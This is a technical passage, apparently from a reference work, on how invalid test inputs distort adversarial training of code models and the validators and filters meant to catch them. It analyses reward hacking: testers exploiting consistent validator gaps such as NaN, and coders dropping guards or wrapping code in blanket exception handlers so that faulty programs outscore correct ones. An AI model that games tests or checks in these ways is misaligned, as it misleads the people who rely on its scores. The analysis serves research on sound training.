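*CodeHacker* used its validators to check four existing datasets' tests for a random sample of 2,000 problems. The table shows the results alongside a measurement from Zhou and colleagues, who ran correct human-written programs on the same datasets' tests for 7,538 problems.

| Dataset | In-domain tests (*CodeHacker*) | Correct programs rejected (Zhou and colleagues) |
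|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.41% | 46.3% |
| TACO | 81.84% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 97.32% | 25.8% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.66% | 31.6% |

The first column shows a clear benefit from validation. CodeContests made its tests by altering existing inputs, and TACO had a language model write them. The other two datasets used validators. TACO is the closest of the four to an untrained test-writing model, and its figure suggests that such a model writes an invalid input nearly one time in five when its inputs aren't checked, though newer models may do better.

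These figures depend on the validators used. *CodeHacker* reports 100% for its own augmented dataset, but that dataset contains only tests that the same validators accepted. *CodeContests+* likewise scored 100% with its own validators and 99.66% with someone else's. For the original CodeContests, Wang and colleagues found that 67.1% of 1.18 million generated tests were legal, compared with 71.41% here. The gap could come from different samples of problems or from validators that are too strict or too loose.

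The 18% of TACO's tests that are illegal may also weaken a safeguard in TCS, which trains on TACO and attacks only programs that fail at least one dataset test. Some of those programs may be correct and have failed only because a test was illegal, so the tester may still be given correct programs to attack. How often this happens depends on how Xu and colleagues cleaned the data.

Invalid inputs can't fully explain the rejection rates in the second column. CodeContests is the worst on both measures, and in a sample of 10,166 of its problems, Wang and colleagues found over 4,000 whose tests rejected at least nine in ten correct programs. Zhou and colleagues attribute the high rates largely to invalid inputs. A program has to pass every test, so one illegal input can be enough to reject a correct program. But *CodeContests+* has almost no illegal tests and still rejects more correct programs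 than TACO does in the table.

One possible explanation is that some problems have several right answers. But *CodeContests+* provides special checkers for such problems, and *CodeHacker*, after improving those checkers, found that its tests reject only 3% to 4% of correct programs. The two measurements used different problems, programs and software, and nobody seems to have reconciled them.

The best evidence that doesn't rely on a validator comes from a manual check, in which expert competitive programmers examined 600 randomly chosen hacks from *CodeHacker* and found every input legal. If the sample was random and the experts made no mistakes, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of all hacks have illegal inputs.

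### The masking effect

Removing illegal tests can make a test set look worse. On 1,000 problems that need special checkers, the tests in *CodeContests+* rejected 82.18% of wrong programs. This fell to 82.08% after *CodeHacker* removed the inputs that its improved validators found illegal. Some wrong programs had failed only on illegal inputs, which hid that no legal test caught them. *CodeHacker* calls this a masking effect.

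Program D from the previous section mishandles duplicates and has a guard against illegal values of k. Suppose its only tests are T2 and a list without repeated values. D fails T2 because of the guard, so it is rightly labelled faulty, but the failure has nothing to do with duplicates. If the precondition check removes T2, D passes. Adding T1 then makes D fail because of how it handles duplicates.

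Removing tests can never make a program fail, so the direction of the change was certain and only its size is informative. The change is small because the dataset had so few illegal tests. Removing them also raised the share of correct programs that passed from 95.34% to 95.50%. The illegal tests had therefore wrongly rejected 0.16% of correct programs, while adding only 0.10 percentage points to the share of wrong programs caught. The difference between these figures is weak evidence without error margins, but it doesn't suggest that the illegal tests were useful.

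Legal tests more than made up for the loss. When *CodeHacker* improved the checkers and added its own hacks, the share of wrong programs rejected rose to 96.05%. The hacks also lowered the share of correct programs that passed, from 96.62% to 96.38%. *CodeHacker* attributes this drop to bugs that the hacks found in programs Codeforces had accepted. Illegal hacks would also lower the figure, but the manual check makes this less likely.

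Adding a validator to a training loop should have a similar effect. The tester's measured success will probably fall at first, so anyone who judges the change by the number of programs the tester catches might conclude that the validator was harmful.

### Why a small false-accept rate still matters

A validator that lets through only 2% of illegal inputs may still not be good enough, as the following calculation, original to this reference, shows. Suppose the tester proposes 1,000 inputs, and the coder's programs fail on 1% of legal inputs and 60% of illegal ones. The validator accepts every legal input. The table compares a tester that proposes 10% illegal inputs with one that proposes 50%.

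| | 10% illegal | 50% illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal proposals | 100 | 500 |
| Illegal proposals accepted (2%) | 2 | 10 |
| Successful illegal attacks (60%) | 1.2 | 6 |
| Legal proposals | 900 | 500 |
| Successful legal attacks (1%) | 9 | 5 |
| Illegal share of accepted tests | 0.2% | 2% |
| Illegal share of successful attacks | 12% | 55% |

If 10% of the tester's proposals are illegal, 99.8% of accepted tests would be legal, a higher share than in any of the four datasets above. Yet about 12% of the successful attacks, which are the tests that earn the adversarial reward, would be illegal. If the tester moves to 50% illegal proposals, about 55% of its successful attacks would be illegal, even with the same validator.

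Whether the tester would drift towards illegal inputs depends on the rest of its reward. If it gets 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, an illegal proposal averages 0.012 and a legal one 0.010, so the tester has a slight incentive to propose illegal inputs. A validity reward easily reverses this. With half the weight on validity, as in Code-A1, a legal test averages about 0.505 and an illegal one about 0.016.

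This result assumes that the validator's mistakes are random, but the validator is a program and makes the same mistake every time. It accepts T6 and every other list containing NaN, so the false-accept rate for these lists is 100%. If these lists make 60% of programs fail, they earn 0.8 each. Training therefore pushes the tester towards the illegal inputs that the validator accepts, though not towards illegal inputs in general. If half of the 100 illegal proposals in the first column exploited a gap like this, they would produce 30 successful attacks, compared with nine from legal inputs, and 77% of successful attacks would be illegal.

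The tester also gets many chances to find a hole in a validator. Code-A1's tester can produce 320 tests each time a problem comes up, and each problem comes up about three times over 111 steps of 256 problems. That makes over 900 attempts per problem, whereas calibration stops after a run of failed attacks. Three visits are probably too few for the tester to learn the flaws of one validator. But if one model wrote all the validators, many of them may share an oversight, such as not checking for NaN or a size limit, and a habit that exploits it would earn reward on many problems.

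The manual check of 600 hacks is consistent with this, because *CodeHacker* works under easier conditions. Its targets are all programs that fail the official tests, so legal attacks often succeed. If they succeed half the time and the other numbers in the first column stay the same, only about 0.3% of successful attacks are illegal. A sample of 600 would contain 1.6 illegal attacks on average, and about one sample in five would contain none. A validator with a 2% false-accept rate could therefore pass this check and still cause trouble once the coder rarely fails on legal inputs. The model that wrote the hacks also wasn't trained against the validator, so the check doesn't measure how well the validator would work against a tester that was.

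### Validators that are too strict

Making the validator stricter can remove the best tests. For example, the mistaken condition `k < len(nums)` from the previous section would reject T4, the legal input on which program B crashes.

One of the validators that *CodeHacker* corrected had this fault. In a Codeforces problem about allocating memory, each request is for a block of size 2 to the power of *b*, where *b* ranges from 0 to 29. The validator from *CodeContests+* required *b* to be at least 1, so no test could include a block of size 1, the smallest size, and a program that mishandled such blocks would have passed.

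In adversarial training, a strict validator also teaches the tester to avoid the boundary, because a legal boundary test that the validator rejects gets no reward, while an easy test from the middle of the range still gets the validity reward. The coder then gets no practice on boundary cases. Strictness can also raise the illegal share of successful attacks. In the first column of the calculation above, if three of the nine successful legal attacks are boundary cases that the validator rejects, and it still misses the same two illegal inputs, six legal successes remain and the illegal share rises from 12% to 17%.

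Some strict validators result from copying what a reference solution can handle. He and colleagues show the model a correct program when it writes the validator, which helps it understand the problem but may also lead it to mistake the program's limits for the problem's. In the original HumanEval, Liu and colleagues found errors in 18 reference solutions, five of which mishandled edge cases such as an empty list or string. A validator modelled on those five solutions could have ruled out the inputs that revealed the errors.

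## Keeping only tests that some program can pass

A training loop with no validator and no trusted reference solution can still check tests against the coder's own programs. A solvability filter runs each test on several of these programs and keeps it only if some of them pass, because a test that no program can pass is probably broken. ACE's rule against inputs that crash every program is one example.

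The idea is older than language models that write tests. Researchers who trained agents in simulated worlds also found that an adversary sets impossible tasks if it is rewarded only when the agents fail.

### Paying for the gap between two solvers

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained an agent to find its way through mazes. A second network, the adversary, designed each maze by placing the start, the goal and the walls. If the adversary is rewarded only when the agent scores badly, it can wall off the goal, so that the agent fails every time and learns nothing.

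The same thing happened with a simulated hopping robot, where the adversary applied forces to the joints. Dennis and colleagues raised the limit on these forces over 300 rounds of training. Once the limit reached its maximum, the adversary made the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of the run.

Their alternative, PAIRED, adds a second agent that tries the same maze. They call the agent they want to train the protagonist and the extra one the antagonist. The adversary's reward is the difference between their scores, called the regret:

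$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist})$$

Both agents score zero on a maze with a walled-off goal, so the adversary gets no reward. Its reward is highest when the antagonist reaches the goal and the protagonist doesn't. If quicker routes score higher, the adversary's best choice is the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, so the mazes get harder only as the protagonist improves.

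On two difficult hand-designed mazes, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials, compared with 10% and 0% for agents trained against the failure-only adversary. Other methods later outperformed PAIRED. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) treats methods that replay earlier environments as the state of the art, and matches them only after modifying PAIRED.

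PAIRED works for mazes because an agent that reaches the goal has proved that a route exists. Passing a test doesn't prove that its input is legal, because some program will often return whatever the test expects. Suppose program A is the protagonist, program B is the antagonist, and the tester offers T2, which sets k to the illegal value 0 and expects 7. B returns 7 and A crashes, so the regret is as large as it can be, even though A is the correct program and B the faulty one.

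### No reward for "always" or "never"

A single model can stand in for both agents if it tries each task several times. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model to propose coding tasks and also to solve them. If the solver's average success rate on a task is *r̄*, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

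Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, but the formula gives the highest reward to a task that the solver manages exactly once. With eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875 and four earn it 0.5. Their description is nearer the truth on average, because a nearly impossible task often ends with no successes at all. If each of *n* attempts succeeds independently with probability *s*, the average reward is

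$$(1-s) - (1-s)^n$$

which for eight attempts is highest when *s* is about 26%.

Illegal inputs hardly arise in Absolute Zero, because no problem statement restricts the input. In a typical task, the solver is given a program and an input and has to predict the output. The right answer is whatever the program returns. The system only has to check that the program runs without an error and returns something, uses no dangerous packages, and gives the same output when run twice. A proposal that fails these checks receives a reward of −1.

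The rule would work less well for a tester, because an illegal test could earn more than a legal one. Suppose the 16 programs that a coder writes for one problem replace the solver's attempts. An illegal test that each program passes 40% of the time would earn 0.60 on average. A very hard legal test that each passes 5% of the time would earn 0.51, and an easy legal test that each passes 95% of the time would earn 0.05.

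### Discarding tests that every program fails

The simplest solvability filter keeps any test that at least one program passes. If *n* programs each pass a test independently with probability *s*, the filter discards it with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

With 16 programs, the chance that the filter discards the hard legal test (*s* = 0.05) is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. For the illegal test (*s* = 0.4), the chance is 0.6¹⁶, or about 0.03%. This makes the filter about 1,500 times as likely to discard the legal test as the illegal one.

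As with ACE, repeated solutions break the assumption that the programs fail independently. The table shows the chance of discarding each test when the 16 programs contain fewer than 16 distinct solutions, assuming that copies always pass or fail together.

| Distinct solutions among the 16 | Hard legal test (5% pass) | Illegal test (40% pass) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 44% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 66% | 1.7% |
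| 4 | 81% | 13% |
| 2 | 90% | 36% |
| 1 | 95% | 60% |

Repetition makes the filter better at removing illegal tests, but it removes even more of the hard legal ones. It can't change which kind is removed more often, because the filter depends only on how often programs pass each test. The filter removes illegal tests more often than legal ones only if programs pass the illegal ones less often.

Requiring more passes doesn't help either. If at least four of 16 independent programs have to pass a test, the filter still keeps 93% of the illegal tests, but now keeps fewer than 1% of the hard legal ones.

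Discarding a legal test that every program fails does little harm to the coder. If all the programs face the same tests and each program's reward is its pass rate, keeping such a test would lower every reward in the same proportion. GRPO's normalisation cancels this out, so the advantages are the same with or without the test. Discarding it mainly harms the tester, which gets no credit for a test that may have exposed a bug in all 16 programs.

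As in ACE, the filter removes T5, which crashes A, B and C, but keeps T2 and T3, because one program passes each. The invalid inputs it misses are the ones on which programs give different results, and rules like Absolute Zero's give a tester the highest reward for these.

Some systems also select tests that reveal differences between programs. *EvolveCoder* (2026) removes tests that nearly all programs pass, then groups the rest by which programs pass them and keeps only a few from each group, which limits near-duplicates. But A, B and C produce a different pattern on each of T1, T2 and T3, so this selection would keep all three tests. An illegal input can look especially valuable because it separates programs that behave the same on every legal test.

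### Agreement among correct solutions

A stronger filter runs the input on several solutions already known to be correct, and keeps it only if they all return the same output. The faulty program B then has no effect on the result. The reference, A and C return the same output on T1 but not on T2 or T3, so the filter keeps T1 and rejects the other two.

It also rejects T6, the list containing NaN that the validator in the previous section wrongly accepted, because the reference and A disagree on it. This works even if nobody thought of NaN in advance. Code-A1 (Wang et al.) uses a single reference, which can't reveal this kind of disagreement.

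The filter misses an invalid input when all the correct solutions return the same output for it. If all three are copies of `sorted(nums)[k-1]`, they all return 7 for T2. Solutions that work differently can also return the same output for an invalid input. Given the list `['b', 'a']` and k = 1, the reference, A and C all return `'a'`, although the problem allows only numbers. Another correct program might first compare each element with infinity, and it would crash on the letters.

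*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) used agreement between solutions on a large scale to build the CodeContests dataset. It made small changes to existing test inputs, such as adding one to an integer or swapping characters, and kept a changed input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output.

Many illegal inputs still got through, since the validators that Wang and colleagues wrote for CodeContests+ reject about a third of these tests. Agreement among 30 solutions therefore doesn't prove that an input is legal. The filter's false-accept rate can't be calculated from this figure alone, because it also depends on how many illegal inputs the filter rejected.

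*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes test inputs of zero where the problem statement specifies a positive integer. It also reports that for 35 of the 122 problems checked, at least one solution labelled correct in the dataset failed the tests. It attributes these failures to both invalid inputs and problems that allow several right answers.

Correct programs can fail on inputs where 30 others agreed because rare disagreements add up over many tests. Suppose 2% of correct programs behave differently from the rest on some illegal input. Thirty randomly chosen correct programs will all follow the majority 55% of the time. If 50 such inputs get into the tests for one problem, and each program deviates on each input independently, 64% of correct programs will fail at least one test.

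#### How many solutions, and whose

More solutions do limit what a tester can gain. Suppose a share *d* of correct programs crash on an illegal input and the others all return the same value. With *m* randomly chosen solutions in the filter, the input gets through with probability (1 − *d*)ᵐ, so the average share of correct programs that it fails, counting rejected inputs as zero, is

$$d\,(1-d)^m$$

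This is largest when *d* is 1/(*m* + 1), so it can't exceed 25% with one solution, 10.5% with three, or 1.2% with thirty, whichever illegal input the tester picks. An input that splits the coder's programs evenly gains the tester almost nothing, because it nearly always splits the filter's solutions too.

This limit holds only if the filter's solutions resemble the coder's correct programs, and they may not. People writing for contests have little reason to check for illegal values, while a language model may check for them often. If 1% of the human solutions raise an error on k = 0, there is a 74% chance that none of thirty will, and the filter will accept the test. If 40% of the coder's correct programs raise an error on k = 0, they will all fail that test.

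The make-up of the group therefore matters more than its size. One guarded solution like program C rejects every illegal k, which thirty copies of the reference can't do. An easy improvement would be to add some of the coder's own programs that pass all the dataset tests. The drawback, as described for ACE, is that a program that passed by luck could cause a good input to be rejected.

#### Problems with several right answers

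Filtering by agreement can also reject good tests. The three-number problem allows answers in any order, so a filter that compares outputs directly would reject inputs with several triplets and keep those with one or none.

Contest organisers deal with this by writing a checker, a program that takes the input, a submission's output and the reference's answer, and decides whether the output is acceptable. Wang and colleagues had a language model write the checkers for CodeContests+. The model looks in the problem statement for hints that several answers are possible, such as permission to print any valid answer, and writes custom logic only if it finds that they are.

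With a checker, the filter can keep an input if every correct solution gives an acceptable output, even if the outputs differ. But illegal inputs are still a problem. No output is right or wrong for k = 0, so the result depends on how someone happened to write the checker.

#### When no solution is known to be correct

Some datasets consist of problems that a language model invented, with no human solutions. *rStar-Coder* (2025) has a model write several solutions to each such problem and runs them on at least 50 inputs. If a majority of the solutions produce identical outputs on every input, it treats those outputs and solutions as correct.

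The argument for this is that wrong solutions tend to fail in different ways, so a majority is unlikely to make the same mistakes on 50 inputs. That is reasonable for legal inputs, but on illegal ones, whether programs agree depends on their style, not their correctness. `sorted(nums)[k-1]` is an obvious way to solve the running example in Python, so most of a model's solutions may well return 7 for k = 0.

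Illegal inputs can also have the opposite effect and make the check fail for an entire problem. If one of the 50 inputs splits the solutions so evenly that no majority agrees on the whole set, the other 49 fail with it.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can use the problem statement, while a comparison of outputs cannot. *AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to settle disagreements between programs. The system does no training and runs while answering a problem, when it has at most five public tests and no reference solution.

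The solver role searches for programs that pass the public tests, and the attacker role reads those programs and searches for inputs on which their outputs differ. When the attacker finds one, the same language model acts as an arbiter and receives the problem, the input and the conflicting outputs. If the arbiter considers the input ambiguous or invalid, the system discards it. Otherwise the arbiter picks the correct output, and the system uses the resulting test to penalise the programs that fail it and to screen later ones.

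Rewarding the attacker for disagreement encourages it to try T2 and T3, so the system relies heavily on the arbiter. Li and colleagues compared the arbiter with a majority vote among the programs, using the TACO dataset's correct solutions to decide which of the resulting tests were valid.

| How the system picks the expected output | Valid tests (TACO) | Problems solved (APPS) | Problems solved (TACO) |
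|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 37.88% | 43.67% | 32.67% |
| Language model as arbiter | 79.88% | 49.67% | 37.33% |

The poor result for voting seems at odds with *rStar-Coder*'s argument because the two involve very different inputs. *rStar-Coder* requires the same majority to agree on a whole set of inputs. The attacker in AdverMCTS looks for single inputs on which programs disagree, and a majority is least reliable on those inputs.

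The arbiter is clearly better, but the first column measures agreement with a known solution, and illegal tests like T2 can also agree with that solution. The share of tests that are both legal and correctly labelled could therefore be below 80%.

The arbiter's printed prompt also has no option for rejecting an input, which contradicts the description in the main text. It presents the conflicting outputs, instructs the model to determine which one is correct, and requires the answer to include an output and a list of correct programs. A model that recognised k = 0 as illegal would still have to choose between 7 and an error. Perhaps the system used another version of the prompt, or treated an unusable answer as a rejection. The attacker's prompt does include an instruction to produce inputs that are valid according to the problem description.

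#### How often it penalises correct programs

Li and colleagues also ran the finished tests on programs that had passed the public tests. The finished tests caught 165 of 291 faulty programs (56.7%) but also rejected 16.1% of the correct ones. Li and colleagues call this rejection rate low and take it as a sign that the tests are largely valid.

Apart from timeouts, the 16.1% must come from illegal inputs, wrong choices by the arbiter or problems with several answers, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

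Whether the rate counts as low also depends on how good the solver is. In this experiment there were about as many faulty programs as correct ones, and 79% of the programs that failed the tests were really faulty. If 90% of the programs were correct, and the tests failed faulty and correct programs at the same rates as before, that figure would drop to 28%. Most failures would then be the arbiter's mistakes, just as false failures become the majority when a coder improves during training.

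Li and colleagues varied how many rounds the attacker searches for each input. Going from one round to two raised the share of hard APPS problems solved from 31% to 36%, but further rounds brought no more gains and sometimes did harm. They suggest that a longer search may "over-optimize the divergence objective" and turn up borderline-valid inputs. They didn't count such inputs, so this explanation is untested. But we would expect this from the incentive argument, and the problem appeared after only three or four rounds of search, without any training.

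### RLAC's external validator

In *RLAC*, a critic, which acts as the tester, proposes one way in which another model's answer might be wrong, and an external validator decides whether the flaw is real. This validator checks the critic's whole claim, whereas the programs in the previous section check only an input. *RLAC* applies the method to short biographies and code, but checks whether the critic's claim is fair only for the biographies.

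For a biography, the critic identifies a sentence and a supposedly false claim in it. The validator first checks that the sentence makes this claim, then compares the claim with Wikipedia. Without the first check, the critic could get the reward by inventing a falsehood and attributing it to the biography.

For code, the validator runs the input on the model-written reference described earlier and accepts it if the reference returns a value. It has no equivalent of the first check on biographies. A critic that proposes k = 0 faults the program for failing on an input it was never required to handle, which is much like faulting a biography for a claim it doesn't contain.

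*RLAC* makes this more serious by training the critic with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. The critic proposes two tests for each program. If only one succeeds, the two form a pair, and training makes the successful test more likely relative to the other.

Suppose program A is correct and the critic proposes tests T1 and T2. A passes T1 and crashes on T2, so the pair trains the critic to prefer T2. When the program is correct, every such pair trains the critic to prefer a test that fails without revealing a bug.

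#### What the experiments found

The results suggest that the critic also learned to find real bugs. *RLAC* compares its trained critic with one that stays fixed while the coder learns. Over three rounds, the share of tests that exposed errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for the fixed critic but stayed above 39% for the trained one. The validator probably decided which errors counted, so illegal inputs could have raised the trained critic's share. But illegal inputs alone are unlikely to explain why its coder also did better on HumanEval, solving 93.3% of problems compared with 92.1% for the coder trained against the fixed critic and 91.5% before training.

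One example printed in the paper also supports this. The problem is to resize a drawing made of filled and empty pixels, and the coder's program wrongly erases the drawing whenever its size changes. Before training, the critic's test used an empty drawing, which the program handles correctly and which the problem neither allows nor forbids. After training, its test enlarged a completely filled drawing, a legal input that exposes the bug. This is a single example selected for the paper, so it is weak evidence about the rest.

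*RLAC* also tried two sources for the validator's solutions. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions and was also the coder's starting point. The validator's and coder's programs should therefore often behave the same way on illegal inputs, which would give the critic fewer false failures to exploit. Solutions from GPT-4o should differ more from the coder's programs and so produce more false failures. But the coder's average benchmark score was almost the same with either source: 56.5 with GPT-4o's solutions and 56.6 with Qwen's, compared with 55.1 before training. Either the critic proposed few illegal inputs, or they had little effect on scores because the benchmarks test only legal ones.

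A validator that is wrong at random does much more harm. In an experiment on biographies, *RLAC* replaced the validator's decisions with random ones, and the share of correct claims fell slightly, from 61.9% at the start to 60.7%. With the real validator, it rose to 81.7%. But a validator that never checks the domain is right about legal inputs and consistently wrong about certain illegal ones, so the coder's scores can rise while the critic learns to produce illegal inputs.

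### Which filter keeps which test

The table applies the filters to the running example. T1 expects 2, and both illegal tests expect 7. The single-reference row assumes the reference is `sorted(nums)[k-1]` and covers UTRL, Code-A1 and *RLAC*'s code experiments.

| Filter | T1 (legal) | T2 (illegal, k = 0) | T3 (illegal, k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of A, B and C passes | keeps | keeps, since B passes | keeps, since A passes |
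| Some but not all of A, B and C pass | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| A single reference returns the expected output | keeps | keeps | rejects |
| Three copies of that reference agree | keeps | keeps | rejects |
| The reference, A and C agree | keeps | rejects | rejects |
| A language model judges | keeps, if it picks 2 | rejects only if it can declare the input invalid, and does | rejects only if it can declare the input invalid, and does |
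| A validator checks the preconditions | keeps | rejects | rejects |

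## What invalid tests teach the coder

When a check accepts T2, the test counts towards both the coder's reward and the tester's. The coders in UTRL and Code-A1 are the most exposed because they learn entirely from generated tests.

T2 sets k = 0 and expects 7. The faulty program B passes it, and the correct programs A and C fail. If these three programs form a GRPO group and T2 is the only test, B's advantage is +1.4, and A and C get −0.7 each. The update makes the faulty program more likely and both correct ones less likely.

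Legal tests in the same set counteract this. The table gives the pass rates of the three programs and of a copy of the reference.

| Tests in the set | Copy of the reference | A (correct) | B (wrong on duplicates) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T1 and T2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| T1, T4 and T2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With T1 and T2, B ties with the correct programs A and C, so the illegal test cancels the training signal from the legal one. Adding T4 puts A and C ahead of B again. But the copy of the reference gets full marks in every row, so the coder gets the most reward by matching the reference, even on inputs for which the problem requires no particular output.

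A coder that always wrote `sorted(nums)[k-1]` would still be correct, but it would lose A's method, which is faster when the list is long and k is small, and C's guard, which alerts the caller to a mistake. The coder can't copy the reference directly because it can't see it, so it can only pick up habits that earn reward across many problems.

One such habit is to leave out guards that reject illegal inputs. A reference check accepts an illegal test only if the reference returns a value for it, so a program whose guard raises an error on that input always fails the test. Guards have no effect on legal inputs, so adding one can lower the coder's reward but never raise it. This follows from how the check works, but no one seems to have published a count of guards before and after such training.

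### When the error cancels

If all the programs face the same tests, an invalid test that every program fails has no effect on the coder, because GRPO's normalisation cancels it out. T5, the empty list that crashes A, B and C, is one such test. T2 does affect the coder, because B passes it while A and C fail.

If a bug is rare, a few illegal tests can outweigh the legal tests that catch it. Suppose a set has 38 legal tests, only one of which exposes B's mistake, and two illegal tests like T2. B passes 39 of the 40 tests and C passes 38. The gap is small, but in a group of just these two programs GRPO would give B +1 and C −1. The harm depends less on the share of illegal tests than on how many legal tests catch the bug.

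The closest measurement from real training concerns wrong expected outputs in general. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained coding models on synthetic problems, taking each test's expected output from a majority vote among several model-written solutions. They checked the vote on 500 existing problems with known answers, using 20 tests for each. With eight solutions voting, 5.27% of the outputs were wrong.

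Wu and colleagues give two reasons why the harm may be limited. First, the coder's reward rises with the share of tests it passes, so one wrong output lowers a correct program's score only slightly. If a single failure reduced the reward to zero, and the errors were independent, a correct program would get no reward on about two-thirds of problems with 20 tests. Second, all eight programs for a problem are run on the same tests, which produces the cancellation just described. Wu and colleagues call this cancellation partial and note that errors that depend on the solution remain.

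Illegal inputs are more likely to cause that kind of error. If a problem has only one right answer and a legal test has the wrong expected output, all correct programs fail the test. It then distorts the ranking only when a faulty program happens to give the same wrong output. An illegal input can also separate correct programs from each other, as T2 separates A and C from the copy of the reference. So cancellation probably protects the coder less from illegal inputs than the X-Coder argument suggests.

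Wu and colleagues also checked 150 of their synthetic problems by hand and found wrong test outputs in 12.7% of them. In 94% of these cases the expected outputs were empty, and they added a filter to remove this fault. Most programs would fail such a test, so much of this error would have cancelled even without the filter. The remaining errors may be harder to cancel. In another experiment, replacing two of four voters from one model with two from a different model raised accuracy from 89.9% to 92.6%, which suggests that solutions from the same model share some mistakes. A coder that has learned from those models' solutions may share them too.

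Reinforcement learning still improved X-Coder's larger model, from 64.2% to 67.5% on one version of the LiveCodeBench benchmark and from 59.1% to 63.4% on another. Training can evidently work even when some outputs are wrong, though we can't tell from these scores how much more the model would have improved if they had all been correct.

In Code-A1 the cancellation is weaker still, because the tester writes separate tests for each program. If two copies of C are identical but the tester sets k to 0 in one of its 40 tests for the first copy and in none for the second, the first scores 0.975 and the second scores 1. Random differences like this would average out, but a tester that reads the code can target guards, so guarded programs may get more illegal tests than unguarded ones. The self-play baseline that Wang and colleagues compare with Code-A1 runs every program on every test, so a test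 that all programs fail does cancel there.

### The Mistake Book

Code-A1 also stores tests that the coder's programs fail and reuses them, so an illegal test can affect the coder more than once. This store, which Wang and colleagues call the Mistake Book, keeps a separate list of tests for each problem, with a count for each test. The count goes up when a program fails the test and down when a program passes it, and the test leaves the list when its count reaches zero. When the problem comes up again, the system replays the tests with the highest counts. The pass rates on these old tests and on new tests each make up half of the coder's reward.

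The Mistake Book is meant to stop the coder from forgetting how to fix old bugs, and it seems to help. The table compares the smallest coder (1.5 billion parameters) with and without it.

| Benchmark | With | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 72.69% | 69.66% |
| MBPP+ | 63.33% | 63.94% |
| BigCodeBench | 34.82% | 33.73% |
| Average | 56.95% | 55.78% |

Most of the gain is on HumanEval+, while the score on MBPP+ is slightly lower with the Mistake Book. Any harm from replaying illegal tests is smaller than the average benefit, at least on these benchmarks.

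The rule for removing tests works well for legal tests, which stay while the coder has the bug and are removed after enough programs pass them. An illegal test like T2 can stay even when every program is correct. If 60% of the coder's programs fail it, a visit with eight programs adds 1.6 to its count on average, while a 40% failure rate subtracts the same amount. T2 therefore tends to stay as long as more than half of the programs differ from the reference on k = 0. This is an inference from the rule, since Wang and colleagues don't report how many stored tests have illegal inputs.

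A single stored illegal test can make an incorrect program earn more than correct ones. Suppose T2 is the only stored test for the problem, and all the new tests are legal. The correct programs, A and C, pass every new test but fail T2, so each earns 0.5. B passes T2 and 70% of the new tests, so it earns 0.85. Even if B failed every new test, it would tie with A and C.

Illegal tests that every program fails also do some harm here, because they lower only the stored half of the reward. If T1 is the only stored test, it gives a correct program 0.5 more reward than B. Adding nine illegal tests that every program fails shrinks that difference to 0.05, so the coder gains little from fixing the bug that T1 catches.

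The share of illegal tests in the store should rise as the coder improves, just as false failures make up a growing share of all failures.

One of the sample entries that Wang and colleagues print may be a bad test that stayed. It calls `can_rearrange_to_palindrome` with the string "aa" and the number 1, and expects `False`. Its count is 12, the highest of the entries shown. The string "aa" is already a palindrome, so `False` looks wrong, or at least strange. But they don't print the problem statement, and the number 1 may impose a condition that makes `False` correct.

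The damage in Code-A1's own experiments seems limited. Training passes through the problems only about three times, so a stored test can return at most twice. The numbers of tests entering and leaving the store also converge towards the end of training, so most stored tests don't seem to stay permanently. However, an illegal test also leaves if the coder learns to do what the reference does, so its removal doesn't prove that it was legal.

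### Code that hides its errors

A coder can also protect itself from crashes by catching every error. In Python, code inside a `try` block runs normally, and if it raises an error, the matching `except` block runs instead of the program crashing. Program E is the faulty program B with such a handler around it:

```python
def kth_smallest(nums, k):
    try:
        return sorted(set(nums))[k-1]
    except Exception:
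        return 0
```

T4 is the legal input `[2, 2, 5]` with k = 3, and the right answer is 5. B crashes on it, while E returns 0. A test that checks only for crashes therefore catches B and passes E, although E has the same bug, which is harder to diagnose without a crash.

ACE uses tests of this kind. In their conclusion, Huang and colleagues name `try`/`except` patterns that hide failures as a risk, but they don't measure how often these patterns appear. The table applies ACE's scoring to the running example. T1 to T5 are the tester's inputs, and the assumptions about the weights and about B's results on the dataset tests are the same as before.

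| Program | Dataset tests passed | Tester's inputs survived | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 100% | 3 of 5 | 0.84 |
| B (wrong on duplicates) | 90% | 2 of 5 | 0.70 |
| C (correct, with a guard) | 100% | 2 of 5 | 0.76 |
| E (B with a handler) | 90% | 5 of 5 | 0.94 |

The faulty program E ranks first. Adding its handler to the reference would give a perfect score of 1, so the handler raises the score whether or not the program is correct. ACE would therefore tend to select programs with handlers for fine-tuning, although a program that always returned 0 would fail too many dataset tests to qualify.

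A single program with a blanket handler can also weaken ACE's filter against illegal inputs that crash every program, such as T5. If E is in the group, T5 no longer crashes them all, and ACE labels it desirable.

Ordinary tests with expected outputs also encourage error handlers that return a default value, though less strongly. A crash and a wrong answer both fail the test, so catching the error does no worse than crashing, and the default is sometimes right because many programming problems have 0 or −1 as the answer in special cases. Illegal inputs that pass a reference check encourage handlers in the same way. For example, if a test uses an empty list where the problem forbids one, a program that returns 0 for the sum will often match the reference, while one that raises an error can't.

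#### Examples from 2025 and 2026

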